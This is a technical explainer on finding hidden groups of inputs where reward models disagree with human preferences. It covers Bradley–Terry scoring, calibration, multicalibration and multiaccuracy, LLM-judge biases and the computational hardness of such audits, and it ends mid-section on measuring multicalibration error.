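# Finding hidden subpopulations where reward models fail, without predefined group labels

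## What a reward model is and what counts as a systematic error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt, giving higher scores to responses that people would like better. Developers of large language models use it in place of human raters, who cannot read every response produced during training. To check a reward model, they usually measure how often its scores agree with human choices on pairs of responses it has not seen. Because this measure is an average, a model can do well on it and still repeatedly fail on one kind of input, such as questions about drug doses or answers formatted as bullet points. Someone who already suspects a problem with drug questions can check them separately, but such systematic errors are much harder to find when nobody has listed the groups to check in advance.

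### How preference pairs become a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. The person never supplies a number, so training has to infer scores from choices. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, writes it like this:

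P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. The function σ converts a score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The penalty on a pair is about 0.05 if the chosen response leads by 3 and about 3.05 if it trails by 3.

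The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score for one prompt changes none of the probabilities. Raw scores are therefore not comparable from one prompt to another.

The main use of a trained reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO shifts the language model towards higher scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute and keeps the highest-scoring of N generated responses. In both uses, the score determines which responses are favoured and nobody reads them individually, so an error confined to one kind of prompt can cause bad behaviour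 on those prompts.

### Residuals, calibration and a slice of 300 pairs

The residual of a pair is the label (1 if the person chose the first response, 0 if not) minus the predicted probability that the first response wins. If the model predicts 0.7, the residual is either +0.3 or −0.7, and neither value alone is evidence of a mistake. Averages over many pairs are more useful, but swapping the two responses flips the sign of the residual, so if the responses within each pair are in random order, even large errors on a topic cancel out. One fix is to put the higher-scored response first. The average residual is then the rate of agreement with the labels minus the model's average confidence.

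A reward model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives the first response probability v of winning, the first response wins a fraction v of the time. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size. The uncertainty methods that *RewardUQ* compares in detail all have an expected calibration error below 0.1 on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models.

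Calibration measured over all cases pools unlike ones, though. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain under two different seasonal patterns. It rains on 20% of the days in one and 40% in the other. The forecast is calibrated over the pooled days, but it is too high for the first pattern and too low for the second.

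A group is any subset of inputs that some rule picks out. Groups may overlap, so one pair can belong to both "coding questions" and "one answer is much longer than the other". A slice is a group that a search algorithm returns because its members have high error and share a property that somebody could describe. The second requirement is called coherence.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pairs. The reward model agrees with the human label on 40% of the 300 pairs that form a slice, and on 82% of the other 9,700. That makes 120 + 7,954 = 8,074 agreements, or 80.7% overall. If the slice were repaired so that it also reached 82%, overall agreement would rise by only 1.3 points, to 82.0%. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the standard error alone is about 1.2 points, so a developer comparing models by overall agreement would barely notice the fault or its repair. Overall calibration error also barely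 reflects the fault. If the model's average confidence inside the slice is 75%, the average residual there is −0.35, which is large, but the slice is only 3% of the data and adds about 0.01 to the overall calibration error.

### Prompts, responses and annotators

One kind of group is a region of prompts, which is a set of requests with something in common, such as tax questions or prompts that mention the user's sex. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test of the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B that changed only the demographic attribute in the prompt and held the response fixed. The same response scored systematically higher when the attribute was white or male. It is unclear how much harm this does, because Bradley–Terry training leaves the general level of a prompt's scores undetermined, and GRPO compares responses to the same prompt,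 so a bonus added equally to every response to a prompt cancels out. The paper also found a bonus for content tailored to the prompt, which does affect the language model being trained.

Groups can also be defined by attributes of the responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features suspected of causing errors: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used a language model to rewrite responses to contain more of one feature while keeping the rest unchanged as far as possible, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% on vagueness and jargon but only about 15% on list formatting. The paper calls this miscalibration, meaning disagreement with a majority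 vote, but a model could disagree often and still be calibrated in the sense above. The training data is a likely source of these errors. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, a strong enough preference for a model to learn as a shortcut. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) gives examples involving dialect, in which a reward model reversed its choice when the text was in African American Language.

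Subpopulations can also be groups of annotators. Most work on fairness in reward models concerns these groups, and it shows how an audit works when the groups are already labeled. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two populations with conflicting tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. With equal numbers from each, test accuracy was 66.8% for one population and 70.4% for the other. At a ratio of ten to one, it was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority. The average weighted by population is 68.9%, which looks respectable, while the paper reports the plain mean of 56.8%. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the population-weighted average of the groups' preferences, so a small group has little influence.

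Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, ran the audit on ratings from real people. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 participants from around the world rated language-model responses and reported nine attributes, including age, gender, religion, ethnicity and location. For each group, they computed the share of response pairs that the reward model and the user ranked the same way. They then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares for each attribute. Across nine reward models, the gap was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender.

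The gaps on religion are large partly by chance, because they compare the extremes of many groups, some of them small. One model's 10.1-point gap had a p-value of 0.22. The evidence on location is firmer for most of the models, even though the gaps are smaller. Reducing gaps between groups can also worsen a model's performance elsewhere. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to score different groups' perspectives equally, the average gap fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's score on hard chat comparisons fell from 84.9 to 73.9.

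All of this requires that somebody chose the nine attributes and that the participants reported them. An algorithm can't instead discover hidden groups of annotators from ordinary preference data. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that once a dataset drops the annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit it equally well. For example, if half the annotators prefer the longer answer to one question and half prefer the longer answer to the next, the pooled labels can't show whether they are the same people. Demographic labels wouldn't fully solve this, since annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. But the text of the prompts and responses is in the data, so a search without group labels can look for regions of prompts and attributes of responses where the reward model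 fails.

### Disagreement is not the same as error

A reward model's errors are judged against human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind using labels this way: each person has a preference about the responses, the annotation task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they sorted samples of these pairs by cause, the most common was disagreement about how long an answer should be. Unclear prompts accounted for about a fifth. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample, so most of the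 divergence seems to come from taste or interpretation.

Some labels are also mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards labels that contradict themselves and keeps differences of judgement as information. This approach seems right but has limited use, because most disputed pairs have no self-contradictory labels.

The two sources of a high residual can be written down separately. Let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and p the model's probability. For an annotator drawn at random, the expected squared residual is

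p*(1 − p*) + (p − p*)²

The first term is irreducible disagreement, which no reward model can remove, and the second is model error. The first term reaches its maximum of 0.25 when opinion splits evenly, and even a flawless reward model then agrees with the labels only half the time. A search for high loss or low agreement will tend to select such regions, and may report differences in taste as model failures.

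In the 10,000-pair example, split opinion alone doesn't explain the slice's 40% agreement. It can lower agreement to 50% but, apart from sampling noise, no further. With 300 pairs the standard error is about 2.8 points, so 40% means that the labels disagree with the model more often than not. This assumes that nobody picked the slice for its low score, which is exactly what a search does. A slice at 60% would be ambiguous, because at least two situations produce that score. Opinion might split 60 to 40 with the model always siding with the majority, or 90 to 10 with the model siding with the majority on only five pairs in eight.

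Averaging the residuals over a group cancels out the annotators' disagreement and leaves the average of p* − p, the true preference probability minus the model's confidence. Suppose p* averages 0.6 in a group. If the model's confidence is 0.9 throughout the group, the average residual is −0.3, so its confidence is too high on average. If its confidence is 0.6, the average residual is zero, but the model may still be wrong on individual pairs because errors in opposite directions cancel. Detecting those errors takes several votes on each pair or a finer division of the group. Multicalibration uses finer divisions, requiring calibration on every group in a large class at once.

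Calibration also depends on how the dataset turned votes into labels. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, one randomly drawn vote favours it 60% of the time, the majority of three votes favours it 64.8% of the time, and the majority of a large panel favours it nearly always. A model calibrated to one of these kinds of label is therefore miscalibrated to the other two.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split. This is too strong mathematically, because the Bradley–Terry loss on individual votes is lowest when the model gives an evenly split pair a probability of 0.5. However, a probability of 0.5 doesn't show whether people are divided or indifferent. The claim does describe actual models fairly well. Zhang and colleagues tested whether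 small score differences indicate divided annotators, and standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. So where opinion is split, a model may still be making a real error by being too confident, even though it cannot agree with the labels much more often.

### When the reference is another language model

Human labels are expensive, so an audit may instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, but the judge's errors then affect the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If a judge with those error rates marked each of the reward model's choices in the example as right or wrong, measured accuracy would rise from 40% to 54% in the slice and fall from 82% to 79% elsewhere, shrinking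 the gap from 42 points to 25. A formula can correct this bias if the judge's error rates are known or can be estimated from a human-labelled sample.

That calculation assumes the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, which is especially doubtful in a hidden slice. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM evaluators favoured the more sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. A reward model with the same bias would look accurate to such a judge on the pairs where it fails. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a related effect on questions with known answers. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, and they overrated models from their own family the most.

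Adding LLM judges provides limited extra evidence because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3% against 64.6%). A judge's verdict can therefore make a contested slice look settled, so an auditor needs some human labels from within a slice, preferably more than one per pair, before calling it an error.

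## What multicalibration guarantees for preference predictions

Multicalibration requires the predictions within a group to match the outcomes at every level of confidence, which keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed it to protect people from unfair predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The definitions and theorems apply to any yes-or-no outcome, including which of two responses a person prefers, but they are mathematical results, not measurements of reward models. Part of the theory is also much weaker for preference pairs, because they have a symmetry that loan applicants lack.

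### The two definitions

As before, p is the model's probability that the first response wins, and p* is the share of annotators who prefer it. Let C be the group class, the collection of groups that the audit searches. For a tolerance α, the two requirements are:

Multiaccuracy: |E[p* − p | S]| ≤ α for every group S in C

Multicalibration: |E[p* | S, p = v] − v| ≤ α for every group S in C and every prediction value v

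Here E[… | S] is the average over the members of S. The second definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, so a few pairs with an unusual prediction value can't make a model fail. Auditors can't observe p*, so they use average residuals instead.

Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair in a group, and the model gives the first response a probability of 1 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest. The model's average prediction is correct, so it passes the first test on this group, but it fails the second at both prediction values. Suppose instead that the first response always wins in one half of a group and never wins in the other, while the model predicts 0.5 throughout. The model is calibrated on the whole group and fails only if C also contains one of the halves, so the strength of multicalibration depends heavily on which groups are in the class.

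### Which groups the guarantee covers

Multicalibration guarantees nothing about groups outside C. If C consists of small decision trees over an embedding, and the embedding doesn't separate one dialect from another, a model can pass the audit and still fail on one of the dialects.

C cannot include every possible group, because an auditor could then look at the labels and choose the pairs that the model got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that accuracy on every subset would amount to perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They therefore limit C to groups that a bounded computation can identify from the data, such as combinations of four attributes. The guarantee is stronger when C includes more of these groups.

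The guarantee also weakens as groups get smaller. Many later papers require a group's share of the pairs, multiplied by its absolute average residual, to be at most τ. With τ = 0.01, the average residual can reach 0.05 in a group that makes up 20% of the data and 0.33 in one that makes up 3%. In a 1% group it can reach 1, the largest possible value, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The 300-pair slice described earlier, with 3% of the data and an average residual of −0.35, would barely exceed the limit, at 0.0105. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead apply the same tolerance to the average error within each group, but they require every group to exceed a minimum size. With a minimum of 5%, the guarantee would not cover the slice.

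Multicalibration gives a group outside C some protection if it nearly coincides with a group in C. Suppose a hidden slice makes up a share m of the data and differs from some group in C on a share ε of the data. Residuals are at most 1 in absolute value, so the slice's average residual is at most (τ + ε)/m. For a 3% slice with τ and ε both at 0.5%, the bound is 0.33, so even a close match leaves room for a serious error.

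### Finding a bad cell and patching it

The standard algorithm both audits a predictor and repairs it. Starting from a reward model's own Bradley–Terry probabilities, it works as follows:

1. Divide the predictions into levels, for example ten levels of width 0.1.
2. For each group and each level, take the pairs that belong to both (call this a cell) and compute their average residual, skipping cells with too few pairs.
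3. If a cell's average residual d exceeds the tolerance in size, add d to every prediction in the cell. Cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Sort the new predictions into levels and repeat until no cell exceeds the tolerance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start by predicting 0.5 for every case and finish by replacing the predictions in each level with their average. When C contains too many groups to check one by one, a learning algorithm has to search them in step 2, and that search can be computationally hard.

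Groups overlap, so a patch for medical questions may spoil the predictions for long answers and force another patch there. It is not obvious that the process ever stops. The proof that it does tracks the squared error, the average of (p* − p)². For a cell with a share m of the data, adding d lowers the squared error by

m · (E[(p* − p)²] − E[(p* − p − d)²]) = m · (2d · E[p* − p] − d²) = m · d²

where the averages run over the cell. The last step holds because d is the cell's average of p* − p. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only help, since p* lies between them.

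For example, a cell might hold 5% of the pairs, with the model predicting 0.80 for the first response when people choose it 55% of the time. Then d is −0.25, so the patch lowers the squared error by 0.05 × 0.0625, or about 0.0031. The squared error measured against the labels falls by the same amount, since inside the cell it drops from 0.310 to 0.2475, a difference of 0.0625. If the true rate is 55% on every pair in the cell, the remaining 0.2475 is disagreement among annotators.

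Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of patches is limited. If every patched cell holds at least 1% of the data and has an average residual of at least 0.1, each patch reduces the squared error by at least 0.0001. A model that starts with a squared error of 0.05 relative to p* therefore needs at most 500 patches. The limit grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks, partly because the algorithm must then examine smaller cells.

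In practice the auditor estimates d from a sample. If the estimate is off by e, the same algebra gives a reduction of m · (d² − e²), so a patch helps only when e is smaller in magnitude than d. Patching small cells is risky because their estimates tend to have larger errors. The auditor also can't fix the list of cells in advance, because the levels change after every patch.

Making a predictor multicalibrated adds almost nothing to its squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be made multicalibrated with tolerance α while increasing its squared error by less than 6α, and that the error falls if the predictions change a lot. The effect on agreement with human choices varies more. If a prediction moves from 0.80 to 0.55, the model still prefers the same response, so agreement doesn't change. In the 300-pair slice, agreement was 40%. If the model's confidence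 was 0.75 on every pair there, the patch lowers it to 0.40, which reverses the choices and raises agreement to 60%.

The patched probabilities may no longer correspond to any set of reward scores. Suppose three responses to one prompt have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.73 for each neighbouring pair and 0.88 for the outer pair. If a patch lowers 0.88 to 0.70 and leaves the other two unchanged, no three scores can produce all three probabilities, because two probabilities of 0.73 force the third to be 0.88. Thies and colleagues found a related problem in ranking data that didn't involve reward models. A method that predicted each pairwise probability separately was well calibrated on pairs, but became poorly calibrated when they converted the probabilities into one score per item. A developer can use patched probabilities directly to filter preference data or to decide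 which pairs need human review. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, so the audit can locate the fault, but fixing it may require retraining.

### Why random order hides errors on groups of prompts

A reward model is order-consistent if its prediction changes from p to 1 − p when the two responses are swapped and the label changes from y to 1 − y. All Bradley–Terry reward models have this property. The swap flips the sign of the residual, so if the order is random, the expected residual is zero on any group whose membership doesn't depend on the order. Such groups include those defined by the prompt alone and those defined by a symmetric property of the responses, such as "one answer is much longer than the other". Apart from sampling noise, every order-consistent model satisfies multiaccuracy on these groups, even one that assigns its scores at random, so multiaccuracy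 can't detect the model's failures there.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs about drug doses. The model always gives its favoured response a probability of 0.80, but people agree with it only 55% of the time. With the responses in random order, the favoured one comes first in about half of the pairs:

| Prediction for the first response | Pairs | Wins the model expects | Actual wins | Average residual |
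|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 275 | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 225 | +0.25 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The errors cancel in the group average, even though each prediction level is off by 25 points. Checking overall calibration can also miss the problem. If the test set has 19,000 other pairs on which the model is also 80% confident and people agree 81.3% of the time, agreement over the whole set is 80%. The model is then calibrated overall and multiaccurate on every group of prompts, yet badly overconfident about drug doses. To find this error, an auditor has to check calibration at each prediction level within the group.

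With the higher-scored response first, the average residual on the drug questions becomes −0.25, and a multiaccuracy audit detects it. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel. If the model is 60% confident on half of a group and 90% confident on the other half, and people agree with it 75% of the time on both halves, the average residual is zero again.

Groups that distinguish the first response from the second avoid the cancellation without any reordering. Suppose a model gives the longer response a probability of 0.70 and people choose it 60% of the time. The average residual is −0.10 on pairs where the first response is longer and +0.10 where the second is longer. If the class contains only the group "the lengths differ", these residuals cancel and the audit misses the bias. An auditor looking for biases towards response features therefore needs directional groups, such as "the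 first response is longer". *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a method for correcting LLM judges, searches over the judge's confidence and a representation that de-emphasizes what the two responses have in common.

A test that needs less data than full multicalibration also detects the drug-dose error. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds to multiaccuracy the condition that the average of p · (y − p) over each group must also be near zero. For randomly ordered pairs in a prompt group, this average equals the average of (p − ½) · (y − p), so residuals count for more where the model is more confident. In the drug-dose example it is −0.075. The paper proves that if a model meets both conditions exactly, its predictions can't vary more within a group than the true probabilities do, which rules out this kind of overconfidence. However, the test can miss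 errors that cancel across confidence levels. For example, if people agree with the model 80% of the time where it is 60% confident and 85% of the time where it is 90% confident, and the two cases are equally common, the weighted residuals average to zero.

The cancellation argument fails for many LLM judges, because their choices depend on which response they read first. *DIAL* (2026) handles this by adding a term for each judge's order effect to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a judge gives the better response a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. If the order is random, the judge's average prediction for the first response is 0.60 and the average label is 0.50, so the average residual is −0.10. This residual measures only position bias and would be the same whether or not the judge's preferences matched people's. Human annotators may also favour the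 response they read first, which would raise the average label above 0.50 and produce a residual even for a flawless reward model.

### What overall calibration adds to multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration, so theorists have asked what it guarantees when the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, a combination they call calibrated multiaccuracy. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) compares predictors by their correlation with the labels. For a rule that always picks a winner, correlation is twice its accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy is a correlation of 0.5.

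Suppose the best rule in C has correlation α with the labels, and we pick winners by checking whether a multiaccurate predictor's output is above or below 0.5. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that these choices have a correlation of at least 2α − 1 with the labels. A rule in C that is 90% accurate thus guarantees choices that are at least 80% accurate, but a rule that is 75% accurate guarantees nothing better than chance. This limit comes partly from multiaccuracy itself, not only from the 0.5 cutoff. The same paper constructs a case where C contains a rule with correlation 0.5, but no transformation of the multiaccurate predictor's output has any correlation with the labels.

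If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated overall, its choices are at least as accurate as those of the best rule in C, up to the tolerances. Achieving both takes about the same resources as achieving multiaccuracy alone. A calibrated predictor can be useless only if its predictions stay near 0.5, since any confident prediction must be right about as often as its stated probability. Multiaccuracy prevents this when some rule in C predicts the labels well.

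For reward models, this result is useful when C contains directional rules such as "prefer the response with a list". In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, that rule matched the annotators on 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list (a correlation of 0.31). On such pairs, calibrated multiaccuracy would guarantee a model about as accurate as the rule, while multiaccuracy alone would guarantee nothing about the model's accuracy.

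The result is little help with hidden groups of prompts, because it concerns average accuracy over the whole population and doesn't guarantee calibration within any group. When responses are randomly ordered, membership in a prompt group is also uncorrelated with the label, so multiaccuracy on such groups adds nothing. The model that was overconfident about drug doses was both calibrated overall and multiaccurate. Calibrated multiaccuracy may be a sensible target for predicting loan repayment, but finding bad regions of prompts in preference data requires an auditor to reorder the responses, add the confidence-weighted condition or check each prediction level.

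Thies and colleagues measured the overall calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but ranking the models by calibration did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The association was weakest on mathematics and on following precise instructions, possibly because a small mistake there can make a whole answer wrong. These results are for the benchmark's named categories and don't come from a search for unlisted groups.

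### Telling simulated labels from human ones

Multicalibration can be described equivalently in terms of tests. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares real labels with simulated ones drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if every test accepts real and simulated labels at nearly the same rate. Tests that receive only the case and its label correspond to multiaccuracy, and tests that also receive the prediction correspond to multicalibration. In the 5% cell above, the test "the pair is in this cell and the first response won" accepts 2.75% of cases with human labels and 4% with simulated ones. Dividing the difference of 1.25 points by the cell's share gives the error of 0.25. Dwork and colleagues also define two stronger versions, in which the tester may query the model on new inputs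 or read its code. With queries, an auditor of a reward model could change one attribute of a prompt and score it again. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, in some cases no efficient predictor can pass even efficient tests that use queries. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should have query access to a model and not only its past predictions. A model that passes every test in the set may still differ from the true probabilities in ways that none of them can detect.

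### Decisions under many different costs

A multicalibrated predictor also supports good decisions when the loss function isn't known in advance. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines an omnipredictor as a predictor whose output can be given a simple transformation, for every loss function in a family, that does almost as well as the best rule in C for that loss. The paper proves that multicalibration over C is enough for all convex loss functions that don't change too steeply. Suppose a developer can accept a reward model's choice automatically, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or send the pair to human review, with a loss of 0.3. At a stated confidence of 0.80, accepting appears to have an expected loss of 0.20. If people agree with the choice only 55% of the time, the expected loss is actually 0.45, and review would have had the lower loss. After the confidence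 is patched to 0.55, the same calculation sends the pair to review. If the loss for review later rises to 0.5, the developer can accept the choice again without retraining anything.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works. If labels really came from the predictor's probabilities, acting on those probabilities would be optimal by definition. If no relevant test can distinguish those labels from real ones, acting on the probabilities must be nearly optimal for real labels too. The argument uses calibration to estimate the loss of the chosen actions correctly, and multiaccuracy to do the same for the competing rules. For the logistic loss and its relatives, calibrated multiaccuracy over C is therefore enough. In general, the multiaccuracy condition has to cover functions built from both the rules and the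 losses. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) states the resulting bound, which is that the excess loss is at most the sum of the calibration and multiaccuracy errors. This bound only compares against rules in C, so if C is too crude to pick out drug questions, the bound gives no assurance about decisions on them. Multicalibration over C also isn't always enough for non-convex losses, or for competing against rules that apply a cutoff to functions in C.

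## How much computation and data an audit needs

A multicalibration audit has to search the group class for a group on which the model fails. If the class is a short list, the auditor can simply compute the average residual on each group. Suppose an auditor has tagged every pair with 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as "the prompt mentions a medicine". About 470,000 groups combine at most four of these attributes, each either present or absent, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Without the limit of four there are 3³⁰ groups, or about 200 trillion. If the groups are regions of an embedding, there are infinitely many. The auditor then needs an algorithm that finds the worst group without checking each one, and for several simple classes no fast algorithm can do that on every dataset. Examining more groups also requires more labeled data, because the worst group will look worse by chance,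 and the auditor can't otherwise tell whether the model really fails on it.

### Finding a bad group is a learning problem

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, studied classifiers that accept or reject people. A classifier can look fair on every listed attribute and still be unfair to a combination of them. For example, if it accepts only black men and white women, and all four combinations are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. To catch such cases, Kearns and colleagues score a group by its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Their theorems hold for any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a reward model disagreed with the human label.

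A short calculation turns the search for such a group into a prediction problem. Weight the pairs so that the reward model's errors and its correct choices each carry half of the total weight. Take a group with a share α of the weight and an error rate of ½ + β, and use membership as a prediction, so that members count as errors and non-members as correct choices. The prediction is right about the errors inside the group, which carry weight α(½ + β), and about the correct choices outside it, which carry ½ − α(½ − β). Its accuracy is therefore

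α(½ + β) + ½ − α(½ − β) = ½ + 2αβ

So the group with the largest share times gap is also the one whose membership best predicts the model's errors. An audit of residuals works the same way, with each residual's sign as the label and its size as the weight.

In the running example of 10,000 pairs, the 300-pair slice contains 180 of the model's 1,926 errors (9.3%) and 120 of its 8,074 correct choices (1.5%). After the reweighting, membership in the slice therefore predicts errors with an accuracy of 53.9%. Even a perfect description of this slice, where agreement is 42 points lower than elsewhere, predicts errors only slightly better than chance, because most errors lie outside it. Auditing therefore corresponds to a modest learning task called weak agnostic learning. If some group in the class predicts the labels with an error rate of at most ½ − ε, the algorithm must return a group with an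 error rate of at most ½ − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An algorithm for either problem can be converted into one for the other, with a loss of about a factor of two in the size of the violation. Known hardness results for learning therefore apply to auditing too. Under standard assumptions, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can audit groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, linear threshold functions or threshold functions of low-degree polynomials. This includes linear threshold functions over an embedding, which are about the simplest group definition anyone would try on a reward model.

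### Well-behaved data helps only a little

The distributions in these hardness results can be chosen to make auditing hard. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) instead studies features that follow a standard Gaussian distribution and groups that are halfspaces, meaning all the points on one side of a plane. If every plane passes through the centre of the data, the paper's algorithm finds a group whose gap is within any fixed tolerance of the largest one, in time polynomial in the number of features. If the planes can lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to find more than a negligible fraction of the largest violation, or even to tell whether there is one. This negative result assumes that "learning with errors", a problem on which much of modern cryptography depends, is hard.

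The positive result is of little use for finding hidden slices. A plane through the centre cuts Gaussian data in half, so every group in the class contains 50% of the inputs. A slice with 3% of the inputs needs a plane far from the centre, which is the hard case. The algorithm also needs too many examples to be practical. The number required is the number of features raised to a power that grows polynomially as the tolerance ε shrinks. If the power were only 1/ε, an embedding with 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.1 would require 10³⁰ examples. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian either, although Hsu and colleagues point out that recent tests can check whether data has the properties these algorithms need.

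*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) rules out most of the remaining possibilities for efficient audits. Even for planes through the centre of Gaussian data, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the tolerance much below 1/√(log d), where d is the number of features. This limit shrinks so slowly as d grows that efficient audits still can't detect small violations.

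### Why auditors use ordinary learning algorithms anyway

Hardness in the worst case means that there are datasets on which every fast algorithm fails, but a given set of preference pairs may not be one of them. The equivalence also holds for each distribution separately, so if logistic regression, boosting or a neural network predicts a model's errors on a particular dataset, it has found a bad group there. Kearns and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. They used linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset about crime in American communities, and trained classifiers whose false positive rates were roughly equal on all the groups the search could find.

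An auditor can check any group a heuristic returns on new data, regardless of how the search worked. But if the heuristic returns nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the heuristic has failed. Hsu and colleagues note that linear regression isn't guaranteed to find a harmed group, even in principle. They raise a similar doubt about mixed-integer programming solvers, which an auditor might use for the search. These solvers get part of their speed from shortcuts that can miss solutions, so it is unsafe to treat "no solution found" as proof of fairness.

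Repairs have the same limitation. A developer who patches a reward model's probabilities until a decision-tree learner finds nothing more to correct has not shown that the result is calibrated on every small decision tree. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes the class that an auditor explores during training from the class on which the finished predictor is multicalibrated, which earlier work often assumed were the same. In practice, the stopping rule determines the second class, and the functions certain to be in it are built from those the search returned during training.

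### Measuring can be harder than learning

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that a fast learner for the group class doesn't remove the computational problem for multicalibration, although the equivalence of auditing and learning suggests it would. The result applies to estimating the multicalibration error of a model that somebody else has trained, as a regulator or a customer would need to do.

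Suppose the predictions take m different values, or levels. Write h(x) = 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else. Okoroafor compares two definitions of the error:

Ordinary error: max over h of Σᵥ |E[h(x) · 1(p = v) · (v − y)]|

Swap error: Σᵥ max over h of |E[h(x) · 1(p = v) · (v − y)]|

Here 1(p = v) is 1 when the prediction equals v and 0 otherwise. The ordinary error sums the errors of a single group over all the levels. The swap error lets the auditor choose a different group at each level, so it is at least as large as the ordinary error.

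Now suppose that the auditor has a fast learner that takes a list of inputs with positive and negative weights and returns the h in the class with the largest weighted sum. The auditor can then compute the swap error with 2m calls. At each of the m levels, one call finds the group with the largest overprediction and another finds the group with the largest underprediction.

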